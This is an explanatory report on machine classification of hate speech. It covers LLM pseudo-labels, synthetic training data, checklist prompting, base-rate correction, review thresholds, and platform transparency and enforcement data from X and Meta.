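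The method of choosing which posts to label usually made little difference to performance. Shubeli and colleagues tried labelling random posts, the posts on which BERT or Llama was least certain, and the posts on which the two models disagreed most. Llama had mislabelled 39.7 per cent of the posts chosen by disagreement, against 25.5 per cent of the random ones, but at 200 labels the mean ROC AUC varied by less than one point between the methods. The exception was HateXplain, where choosing the posts on which Llama was least certain reached the break-even point at 800 labels, while random choice needed 1,200 on one transfer and 1,600 on the other.

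*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann et al., 2026) found much the same for German TikTok comments about immigration. None of the four selection strategies it compared reliably beat random choice. The pool already contained only comments that a language model had judged relevant, so careful selection had less room to help.

### How far these gains carry

The test sets in Shubeli and colleagues' main experiment were easier to classify than a real stream of tweets. The label mappings described earlier removed most merely offensive posts from the Davidson and HateXplain data, and most tweets remaining in the Davidson hate class have the majority label "offensive". Shubeli and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier can therefore do well on the Davidson data by separating insults from ordinary conversation.

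Between 41 and 53 per cent of the test posts were hateful. ROC AUC does not depend on this share, but the usefulness of the classifier's flags does. If the scores of hateful and harmless posts follow two bell curves of equal width, the false-alarm rate can be calculated from the ROC AUC and a chosen threshold. The table assumes a threshold that catches half of the hateful posts.

| Mean ROC AUC | False-alarm rate | Precision, 45% hateful | Precision, 0.7% hateful |
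|---|---|---|---|
| 0.672 (no adaptation) | 26% | 61% | 1.3% |
| 0.861 (Llama's pseudo-labels) | 6% | 87% | 5% |
| 0.914 (pseudo-labels and 2,000 human labels) | 2.7% | 94% | 12% |

Adaptation reduces false alarms by a factor of about ten, but hate speech is so rare on Twitter that seven in eight flagged tweets would still be false alarms.

The figure of 0.914 is also slightly too high, because the researchers picked the best combination for each transfer after seeing the test scores. The best single selection rule, used on all six transfers, reached 0.906. The range of 200 to 800 labels is more reliable, since one fixed rule reproduced it on every transfer, although some gains at the break-even point were smaller than the variation between training runs.

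Human labelling did worse than Llama in two further tests. On HatEval's official test set, Llama had a ROC AUC of 0.763, while BERT with pseudo-labels and 2,000 human labels reached 0.657 starting from Davidson and 0.683 starting from HateXplain. The human labels came from HatEval's training data, where annotators had labelled tweets with certain hashtags as hateful far more often than in the test data. Training on more of these labels teaches BERT an association that does not hold in the test set. Llama had not trained on those labels, and its score fell by less than four points.

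The second test used ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, with every text that matched OLMo's public pretraining data removed. OLMo-7B scored 0.870, so its performance did not depend on the test posts appearing in its pretraining data. The best combinations of human labels and its pseudo-labels averaged 0.861 at 2,000 human labels and never scored higher than OLMo-7B itself.

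Pseudo-labels from a weak model can make a classifier much worse. The one-billion-parameter OLMo scored 0.357 on ToxiGen, which is worse than random, yet 61 per cent of the pool passed the confidence threshold. BERT trained on its labels and 2,000 human ones reached 0.550, compared with 0.800 without the pseudo-labels. High confidence therefore does not show that the labels are accurate, and a team needs to check them against a small human-labelled sample before training on them.

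### Prompted and fine-tuned models

Shubeli and colleagues found that a prompted model far outperformed a transferred BERT. In HateDay, which evaluated models on one day of random tweets, the prompted models did worst, but both findings can be true.

The fine-tuned BERT that Shubeli and colleagues transferred had learned from one small dataset with its own quirks, while the classifiers in HateDay included a commercial service and widely used public models. Shubeli and colleagues' results also favour fine-tuning when there are enough labels from the target data. BERT fine-tuned on 2,000 human labels alone scored 0.891, compared with 0.874 for Llama.

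The tweets also differed. Several of Shubeli and colleagues' prompts define hate broadly. This does little harm on a test set that leaves out most offensive posts, but on a real stream of tweets it would fill the top of the ranking with insults.

The two studies' scoring methods also favoured different models. The HateDay team's coarse scores disadvantaged the prompted models, as described earlier. At a base rate below 1 per cent, average precision also depends almost entirely on the order of the few highest-scored tweets, whereas ROC AUC, which Shubeli and colleagues used, gives every part of the ranking equal weight.

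Prompting newer models does not consistently outperform fine-tuning. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared prompted models with fine-tuned classifiers on four benchmarks, again without offensive posts. The average F1 on the hate class was 0.786 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.780 for DeepSeek V4-Flash and 0.811, the highest, for the older open model Llama-3.1-70B. Antypas and Camacho-Collados's pooled RoBERTa classifier, which has 125 million parameters, scored 0.785. Its training data included tweets from three of the four benchmarks, which helps explain why it scored 0.908 on the Davidson tweets, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.781. On the fourth benchmark, which was new to the classifier, it scored 0.827 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.890.

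On a benchmark of six newer topics, including vaccines and the Capitol riot, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.588, while GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and older model, scored 0.698. Something other than general ability evidently limits these scores. Several prompted models flagged very few posts on some topics. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, caught 3 per cent of the hateful posts about age. These low rates suggest that the models apply a narrow definition of hate speech, which a different prompt or threshold might change.

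Hakimi and colleagues compared training labels from people with labels from GPT-5.2, a 2025 model. People labelled 3,800 comments and GPT-5.2 labelled about 25,000. Both were asked whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed those groups negatively. Classifiers trained on the GPT-5.2 labels scored higher with three of four encoders, with a macro-F1 of 0.771 against 0.726 for one of them. With the fourth, the classifier trained on human labels scored higher, at 0.740 against 0.718. The GPT-5.2 labels cost $28 and the human labels $316.

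With a single general question and 3,800 labels, macro-F1 was 1.8 to 5.0 points lower than with the two-question format. Every language model variant still labelled more comments about border control as hostile than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points. The classifiers trained on model labels also made errors with higher confidence. After training on GPT-5.2's labels, 11 to 30 per cent of errors had a confidence above 0.9, compared with 2 to 14 per cent after training on human labels. A moderation team that has people review only low-confidence posts would therefore miss more of these errors.

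### Training on synthetic posts

Language models can also write the training posts. Zhang and colleagues started with 457,000 short descriptions of imaginary people. GPT-4o had inferred more than half of them from hateful posts on the forum 4chan, and the rest came from a general-purpose collection. They chose 2,285 descriptions that differed from one another as much as possible, then prompted eight language models to write positive and negative remarks about 34 identity groups in each character's voice.

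The process produced 791,283 texts. Six models labelled each one, and a text counted as hate if at least four labelled it hateful. The final training set has 67,452 texts, half of them hateful and spread almost evenly over the groups. In a sample of 400 texts, the models' labels matched the majority human label 87 per cent of the time.

Trained without human-written posts, DeBERTa-v3, an encoder with 184 million parameters, reached an average F1 of 0.775 on the four benchmarks, compared with 0.734 for BERT. Existing classifiers also improved after further training on the synthetic posts. However, one of the four benchmarks is also machine-written and covers the same 34 groups, so the last two columns leave it out.

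| Model | Four benchmarks, before | After | Three human-written benchmarks, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | 0.711 | 0.754 | 0.696 | 0.716 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 0.752 | 0.773 | 0.738 | 0.738 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 0.785 | 0.790 | 0.771 | 0.763 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.707 | 0.784 | 0.682 | 0.759 |

For LFTW-RoBERTa and Cardiff-RoBERTa, the two encoders already trained on large hate speech datasets, all of the gain came from the machine-written benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B also improved on human-written posts, but its starting score came from prompting without any training. The results are also biased slightly upward because the researchers chose the four-of-six rule by testing on HateXplain, one of the three human-written benchmarks.

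Synthetic posts look more useful for new topics. Zhang and colleagues generated 540 labelled texts on the six newer topics and trained classifiers on them. F1 rose from 0.611 to 0.727 for Cardiff-RoBERTa and from 0.610 to 0.767 for Llama-3.1-8B. A platform could do this within days of an event, before it has collected or labelled any posts.

Variety in the training data again mattered more than volume. With 2,000 training texts, DeBERTa-v3 averaged 0.645 when one model had written all of them about one group, and 0.726 when eight models had written about all 34 groups. Dang and colleagues used a simpler method, adding about 46,000 real web texts that a language model had labelled. BERT's overall macro-F1 rose from 0.716 to 0.752, but only because its score on one test set, the Davidson tweets, rose from 0.494 to 0.784. Its unweighted average on the other fifteen test sets fell by about one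 point.

### A checklist instead of one question

*xList-Hate* separates what a post contains from whether it counts as hate speech. A language model answers ten yes-or-no questions about the post, each in a separate prompt, such as whether it targets a protected group, uses a slur, calls for exclusion, incites violence, or only quotes someone else's hatred. A small decision tree, trained on an ordinary labelled dataset, then uses the ten answers to classify the post. The invented tweet about immigrants would get "yes" for a protected target and for exclusion and "no" for a slur. The one about the referee would get "no" for a protected target.

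With Gemma 3 27B, the checklist raised the mean ROC AUC across five test sets from 0.76 with a plain prompt to 0.86. The checklist prompts also contain explanations and examples that the plain prompt lacks, so some of the gain may come from better instructions. Fine-tuning is harder to beat than the plain prompt. The table gives the mean ROC AUC on the four test sets other than the training set.

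| Trained on | Checklist, Gemma 3 27B | Fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.870 | 0.889 | 0.742 |
| HateXplain | 0.883 | 0.864 | 0.688 |
| Stormfront (forum posts) | 0.846 | 0.862 | 0.665 |

The paper concludes that the checklist is more robust than fine-tuning, mainly because its scores fall less on new datasets, relative to its score on the training dataset. A method that starts with a low score can more easily do well on this measure. The smallest model, Llama 3 1B, kept 108 per cent of its score with the checklist and 99 per cent with fine-tuning, but its mean score on new datasets was 0.684 with the checklist and 0.851 with fine-tuning. Across the eight language models and three training sets, fine-tuning did better on new datasets in 16 of 24 comparisons.

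The checklist's main advantage is that it is easy to revise. If a platform decides to allow demeaning remarks and ban only calls for exclusion or violence, the answers stay the same and only the tree has to change. Ten yes-or-no answers have only 1,024 possible combinations, so the tree needs far fewer new labels than an encoder does. However, the checklist requires ten model calls per post, which took 2.7 seconds with Gemma 3 27B on one graphics processor.

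### Matching the remedy to the shift

None of these methods deals specifically with a change in the base rate, and a simple correction does. If only the share of hateful posts has changed, from π to π′, the odds of hate for each post change by a constant factor:

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

Suppose a classifier trained on posts that are 42 per cent hateful gives a post a probability of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. On a stream with 0.7 per cent hate, the correction factor is about 0.0097, so the odds fall to 0.088 and the probability to 8 per cent. If class weights made both classes count equally in training, the old share in the formula is 50 per cent. The correction adjusts the probabilities to the new base rate but keeps the posts in the same order, so it cannot reduce the number of false alarms involved in catching a given share of the hate. It also requires an estimate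 of the new base rate. A random sample of 5,000 tweets is enough for a rough estimate, since about 35 of them would be hateful at a rate of 0.7 per cent.

| Remedy | What it needs | Text shift | Annotation change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | Older labelled datasets | Helps if one of them resembles the new source | Does not help, because it blends the old rules |
| Further pretraining | Unlabelled new posts | Helps a little | Does not help |
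| Pseudo-labels | Unlabelled new posts and a strong language model | Helps a lot | Helps only if the prompt states the new rule and the model follows it |
| Synthetic posts | Language models and a list of new topics or targets | Helps with new topics | Same limit as pseudo-labels |
| Checklist | A language model and a labelled dataset | Helps about as much as fine-tuning a model of the same size | Helps, with a small set of new labels |
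| New human labels | Annotators who apply the current rule | Helps | Helps |

An annotation change always requires new human labels, at least for a test set. A language model can apply a rule given in its prompt, but only human labels can show whether it applied the rule as the platform intended. Those labels must follow the current rule and cover tweets from the current stream. On HatEval's official test set, BERT trained on 2,000 human labels made under a slightly different standard did worse than a language model trained on none of them.

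## What the evidence means for automated moderation

A platform can use a classifier's score to remove a post automatically, to queue it for human review, or to estimate how much hate speech is on the platform. The acceptable amount of error differs greatly between these uses, so a classifier that makes far too many mistakes to remove posts on its own can still help choose which posts moderators review.

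### Choosing a threshold

A wrongful removal silences someone, who then has to notice it and appeal. A false alarm in a review queue takes a few seconds of a moderator's time, so a platform can accept many more false alarms in review than wrongful removals. The classifier's threshold sets the balance between false alarms and missed hate speech.

The classifier from the earlier example catches 80 per cent of hateful tweets and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. The table shows its results on 100,000 tweets, 700 of them hateful, as the threshold rises, again assuming that the scores of hateful and other tweets follow bell curves of equal width.

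| Share of hate caught | Hateful tweets flagged | Hateful tweets missed | Harmless tweets flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 665 | 35 | about 19,900 | 3% |
| 80% | 560 | 140 | about 4,970 | 10% |
| 50% | 350 | 350 | about 640 | 35% |
| 20% | 140 | 560 | about 43 | 76% |
| 5% | 35 | 665 | about 2 | 95% |

The platform has to leave 95 per cent of hateful tweets online if it wants 95 per cent of its automatic removals to be right. Catching 95 per cent of hateful tweets means flagging about 30 harmless tweets for every hateful one.

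Public classifiers do worse than this hypothetical one. On HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues found that even the best classifier for each language or country did not have both precision and recall above 50 per cent at any threshold. The highest F1 was 0.47, in India, where 1.7 per cent of tweets were hateful. At that base rate, the hypothetical classifier would have an F1 of at least 0.53.

A platform can use a strict threshold for removal and a loose one for review at the same time. Let r be the cost of one human review, m the cost of leaving a hateful post up, w the cost of removing a harmless one, and p the probability that a given post is hateful. Leaving the post up then has an expected cost of p × m, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × w. A review costs r, if the reviewer always decides correctly. The cheapest choice is to

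- leave the post up if p is below r / m
- remove it automatically if p is above 1 − r / w
- send it to a person if p lies in between

If missing a hateful post is as bad as having to review 20 posts (m = 20) and wrongly removing a post is as bad as having to review 50 (w = 50), people should review every post whose probability of being hateful is between 0.05 and 0.98. If w is 500, automatic removal starts at 0.998. Platforms can't get m and w from a dataset, because these values express how a platform weighs free expression against the safety of the people under attack.

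The rule also needs accurate probabilities, which classifiers rarely give when the data changes. If scores aren't corrected for the base rate, a platform where hate is rare could remove posts that score 0.9 and be wrong about more than nine in ten of them.

### Counting hate

Someone who only wants to know how much hate a platform carries can live with wrong answers on individual posts, as long as the total is right. The raw total usually isn't. The invented classifier flags 5.5 per cent of the 100,000 tweets when it catches 80 per cent of the hate, about eight times the true share. An analyst who knows its detection rate (TPR) and false-alarm rate (FPR) can correct for this:

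estimated share of hate = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Correcting the share of flagged tweets for the classifier's known error rates gives the right answer of 0.7 per cent hateful tweets if the false-alarm rate is still 5 per cent. If that rate has risen to 5.5 per cent on new tweets and the analyst still assumes 5, the estimate doubles to 1.4 per cent. If it has fallen to 4.5 per cent, the estimate drops to 0.04 per cent. When hate is this rare, a small unnoticed change in the false-alarm rate can shift the estimate by nearly as much as the true share of hateful tweets.

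Labelling a random sample by hand gives a more reliable estimate of the share of tweets that are hateful. At this base rate, people would find about 140 hateful tweets in a sample of 20,000, and sampling error would be about 0.12 percentage points either way. A classifier can still save labour if annotators label a larger fraction of the high-scoring tweets and the analyst gives those tweets proportionally less weight.

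Digiday reports that X put its rate of violating posts at 0.0123 per cent for half a year, by dividing the posts it had removed or labelled by all posts. This measure leaves out violating posts that X did not act on, so a platform that never acted on anything would have a rate of zero. In the second evaluation of HateDay's source data, hateful tweets alone averaged 0.29 per cent under Twitter's own policy, about 24 times as much. The periods and methods differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

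Counting posts also doesn't show how many people see them. Tonneau and colleagues note that two-thirds of social media users in a UNESCO survey said they often encountered hate speech, although it makes up less than 2 per cent of tweets in every HateDay sample. They suggest that recommendation algorithms may amplify it. Platforms aim to reduce views of harmful posts, but outsiders have no view counts for the day HateDay covers.

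### How much people would have to read

Because the public classifiers were too inaccurate to remove tweets on their own, Tonneau and colleagues calculated how much hate could be caught if people reviewed the tweets the classifiers flagged. They ranked each sample by the score of its best classifier and assumed that people would read the highest-scoring tweets. Catching more than 80 per cent of the hate would require people to read at least 10 per cent of all tweets, which is 19,300 tweets a day for Kenya and 5.1 million for English. Reading 10 per cent would catch 70 to 90 per cent of the hate in most languages and countries, but only 40 per cent in Turkish.

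Reading 1 per cent of tweets would catch 20 to 40 per cent of the hateful tweets in most samples. The last column of the table is calculated from the 0.4 per cent of English tweets that are hateful, assuming that English falls within these typical ranges.

| Share of English tweets read | Tweets a day | Hate caught | Hateful tweets per 100 read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 510,000 | 20–40% | 8–16 |
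| 10% | 5.1 million | 70–90% | about 3 |

X's *DSA Transparency Report* for an April-to-September period lists 1,275 content moderators, 1,117 of them with English as their primary working language. If those 1,117 did nothing but read 5.1 million tweets a day, each would have to read about 4,600, or one every six seconds of an eight-hour shift. Tonneau and colleagues also worry about how repeated exposure to such material affects moderators.

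Platforms may need less human labour than this estimate suggests. Tonneau and colleagues point out that platforms have private models, which may be better than the public ones, as well as data on users' histories, their connections and the conversation around a post. User reports and lists of banned words also bring in posts that a classifier would miss. The estimate therefore best reflects what an outsider could do with public tools in 2024. It is optimistic in one respect, because it assumes that reviewers will recognise every hateful tweet they read, when trained annotators often disagree.

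The estimate also depends heavily on Google's Perspective API, which was the best classifier in 10 of HateDay's 12 samples. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, will close it after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access after February and will not help users move to another service. It says that better AI has reduced demand for a separate tool. From January 2027, researchers will not be able to run Perspective on new tweets or update its published scores.

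### What X and Meta disclose

X uses machine learning models together with heuristics, which are simple rules about keywords or patterns of behaviour. It can write these rules quickly when a new kind of violation appears. X's yearly report on terrorist content, *TERREG Report 2025*, also mentions large language models. Some flagged posts go to human reviewers, while the software acts alone on others, depending on how accurate the model has been in the past.

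X says it has people check a sample of each automated system's decisions before launch, then watches for sudden changes in volume or in the rate of successful appeals. These checks can catch a system that has started flagging too much, but they are poor at revealing hate that the system has never flagged. One of X's abuse models also learns from violations that X detected in the past, so it may miss the same kinds of abuse, although X adds random samples of posts to its training data.

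The transparency report breaks down the action X took under its hateful conduct policy, with totals for the 27 EU countries over the six months.

| Action on hateful conduct | By software | By people |
|---|---|---|
| Limited the post's reach | 271,531 | 111,452 |
| Removed the post | 130 | 3,021 |

Software took about 70 per cent of all these actions but almost never removed anything. Limiting a post's reach harms its author less than deleting it, so X can accept more mistakes when it limits reach, much as the cost rule suggests. Under X's violent speech policy, by contrast, software removed about 121,600 posts in the same period.

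The report does not include a direct error rate for these decisions. X instead refers readers to the number of appeals and the number that succeeded. For its separate policy on violent and hateful entities, X received 4,351 appeals in the EU in 2025 and granted 450, or about 10 per cent. Appeal figures leave out users who did not appeal and hate that X missed.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) now requires large platforms to report twice a year on a common template. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) puts the first deadline at the end of February 2026. Platforms must give the share of decisions made with automation and indicators of the automation's accuracy, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. Maynard explains in *EU DSA VLOP Dashboard Data* that the reports for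 the second half of 2025, including those of X and Meta, are the first to give precision and recall for automated detection.

The usefulness of such an indicator depends on which posts are used to calculate it. A platform that calculates recall only from posts its users have reported will overestimate it, because hate speech that nobody reported is left out. An average over all policies can also hide poor results on hate speech, just as weighted F1 hides poor results on a rare class.

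Meta's worldwide figures illustrate both problems. According to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, more than 90 per cent of removals on Facebook and more than 87 per cent on Instagram were correct, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta also reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1 per cent of all content posted. But users posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, and 0.1 per cent of even 100 billion is 100 million.

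These numbers cover all of Meta's policies, not hate speech alone, and precision does not measure how much violating content stayed up. The hypothetical classifier above would also reach about 90 per cent precision if the platform set the threshold high enough, but it would then catch only a tenth of the hateful tweets.

Meta also announced in March 2026 that more advanced AI models would take on more of its moderation. In June, MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) relayed a report that large language models would handle most review requests by the end of the year. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, opened an inquiry into this use of the models on 1 October with *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026).

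The Board is asking how these models compare with existing classifiers and human reviewers, when a case should go to a person, how well the models handle languages with little training data, and how outsiders should test and audit them. It has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system and plans to publish guidance for the whole industry. Its findings could therefore rest on better evidence than outsiders have, but outsiders can check them only if Meta lets the Board publish its test results.

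### When the platform already knows about the post

Hateful posts can stay online because no system detected them or because the platform saw them and left them up. Better classifiers help only with the first problem, and tests of X in 2026 suggest that the second is substantial.

The Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a Washington think tank, described the largest of these tests in *X’s Enforcement Gaps on Dehumanization and Threats of Violence Against Muslims* (2026), published on 13 October. Its researchers used X's search function to find 464 posts from US accounts, written between January and September, and reported all of them to X. Of these, 194 described Muslims as vermin, parasites or the like, 160 called for burning mosques and 110 called for killing Muslims. The posts contained no coded language or deliberate misspellings. The center concludes that X enforces its policies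 inconsistently.

A keyword rule could have found these posts, so the problems that cause BERT to make errors, such as sarcasm or an unfamiliar slur, don't explain why the posts were still online. However, the test cannot show what share of such posts X catches, because any that X had already removed would not have appeared in the search.

How platforms handle reported posts is better evidence about their decisions, because they don't have to detect those posts themselves. *Anti-Muslim Hate and Incitement Surges Online* describes a smaller test, covering six days around the start of March, in which the same center reported 30 posts and X removed 11. CyberWell, a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, reported posts containing an anti-Jewish slur in Arabic to several platforms. X removed none of the posts reported to it, and TikTok removed 80 per cent, according to JNS's *X removed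 none of reported posts using anti-Jewish Arabic slur*.

These organisations campaign against the kind of hate they study, and they choose which posts to report. Counting removals also understates what X does, because its reviewers limited the reach of about 37 hateful posts for every one they removed. A reported post that is still visible may have lost most of its audience. Even so, detection probably does not explain why the removal rate for the same slur was zero on one platform and 80 per cent on another. The platforms may have different rules, or their reviewers may differ in how well they know Arabic.

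The British regulator Ofcom has drawn a similar distinction. X sends Ofcom quarterly data on how it handles users' reports of suspected hate and terrorist content. According to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*, the first set showed that X was reviewing reports faster, but Ofcom still doubted that X was taking down illegal content effectively. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) dates Ofcom's warning to 14 October, the day after the center published its test.

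X's decisions also vary between countries. According to its EU report, people handled nearly all notices of illegal or harmful speech. X blocked the post within the country after 51 per cent of the German notices and 21 per cent of the French ones. Differences in law or in what users report could explain this. A classifier trained on such decisions would learn a different boundary in each country, however well it understood the language.

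### The case for and against automation

Volume is the strongest argument for automation. People posted about 375 million tweets on the day HateDay covers, and no workforce could read them all. The Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, write in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that advanced models could find violations on a scale that human review cannot reach. They also hope for fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users and better moderation in neglected languages. Meta claims its models can work in 98 per cent of the languages people use online.

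Speed also matters, because a post does most of its harm while people are still reading and sharing it. The co-chairs add that automation can spare reviewers from some of the worst material. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), is critical of automation overall but agrees that human review is costly, difficult to scale and often psychologically harmful. CyberWell expects language models to leave human teams more time for difficult cases.

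The main objection to automated moderation is wrongful removal. Tonneau and colleagues warn that automatic removal with public classifiers would delete harmless posts, including those that argue against hate, and fail to protect the people under attack. HateCheck's tests support this, since all three classifiers mislabelled most posts that quote hate to condemn it. The Oversight Board's co-chairs acknowledge that advanced models still have trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language.

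CyberWell makes the same point in its comment to the Board, also called *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). One example is a juice-box emoji that stands for Jews because "juice" sounds similar. CyberWell also argues that platforms enforce their rules inconsistently against accounts with large followings, a problem that a better model alone would not fix.

The errors are also uneven. Classifiers flag tweets in African American English more often than others, partly because the labels are biased. Human checks may be weakest in the languages that classifiers also handle worst. X's software limited the reach of 26,612 posts for hateful conduct in the Netherlands, some of which may have been in English, but neither list of moderators' languages in X's EU report includes Dutch. According to *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, a brief on the website of Denmark's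 higher education ministry, X had no Danish-speaking moderators in the second half of 2025.

Critics of automation also object to its opacity. In 2020 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that automated moderation should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. York and McSherry (2026) accept in their title, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, that it will not be temporary, so transparency and appeals matter more. ECNL wants language models to support human decisions, not replace them.

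Appeals help individual users, but they don't reveal overall error rates. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms under the DSA, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, but not X, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Glismann (2026), in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*, reports that the centre judged the platforms' decisions wrong in more than 1,700 cases, including both removals and posts left up. These cases show that platforms make mistakes, but they include only decisions that users took to the centre.

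This evidence justifies using automation to choose which posts people review first, and perhaps to limit a post's reach while it awaits review. The case for removing hate speech automatically is weak except for a narrow range of explicit posts, and even for those a platform has to show that its software can tell a threat from a news report quoting one. Newer language models may widen that range, but GPT-5.1 still had very low precision on the random tweets from 2022, and platforms that use other models have not yet given outsiders a way to check whether those models do better.

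### What a test has to contain

A test score can justify trust in a moderation system only if the test uses a random sample of current posts from the platform. Samples drawn from keyword searches, user reports or posts the classifier has already flagged leave out the hate speech that the system is most likely to miss.

Measuring precision is cheap because people only have to label some of the flagged posts, but measuring recall costs more. The 140 hateful tweets that the invented classifier misses are spread among about 94,500 that it did not flag, or one in 675, so finding 50 of them would mean labeling about 34,000 tweets. At the roughly eight cents per comment that Hakimi and colleagues paid, labeling each tweet once would cost less than $3,000. A large platform can easily afford this, even with three annotators per tweet and in many languages.

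In a test of a moderation classifier, annotators have to apply the platform's own rule, written in enough detail that trained people agree on most posts. Academic datasets are labeled under different rules, and a flag that is correct under one rule can be a false alarm under another, even if the classifier hasn't changed. The test should also record what the platform did with each hateful post, because a post that reviewers saw and left up needs a different remedy from one that no system flagged.

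Results need to be reported separately for each language and for each group that hate targets or that classifiers tend to flag wrongly. An overall figure can look good while the system fails Turkish speakers or flags harmless posts in African American English. The most useful comparison between groups of authors is the share of their harmless posts that the system flags, and the annotators who decide which posts are harmless must know the dialect. Small groups need larger samples. If 0.2 per cent of posts in a language are hateful, a random sample of 20,000 tweets contains only about 40 hateful ones. If the system catches half of those, its true recall could be anywhere from about 35 to 65 per cent.

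A single test also goes out of date as topics, users and the classifier change. The platform should repeat it every few months with a fresh random sample, the same threshold and the same guidelines, and have the annotators relabel a fixed set of older posts each time. If those labels change, the annotators are applying the guidelines differently. If they stay the same but the error rates rise, either the posts or the classifier has changed, and running the previous version of the classifier on the new sample will show which.
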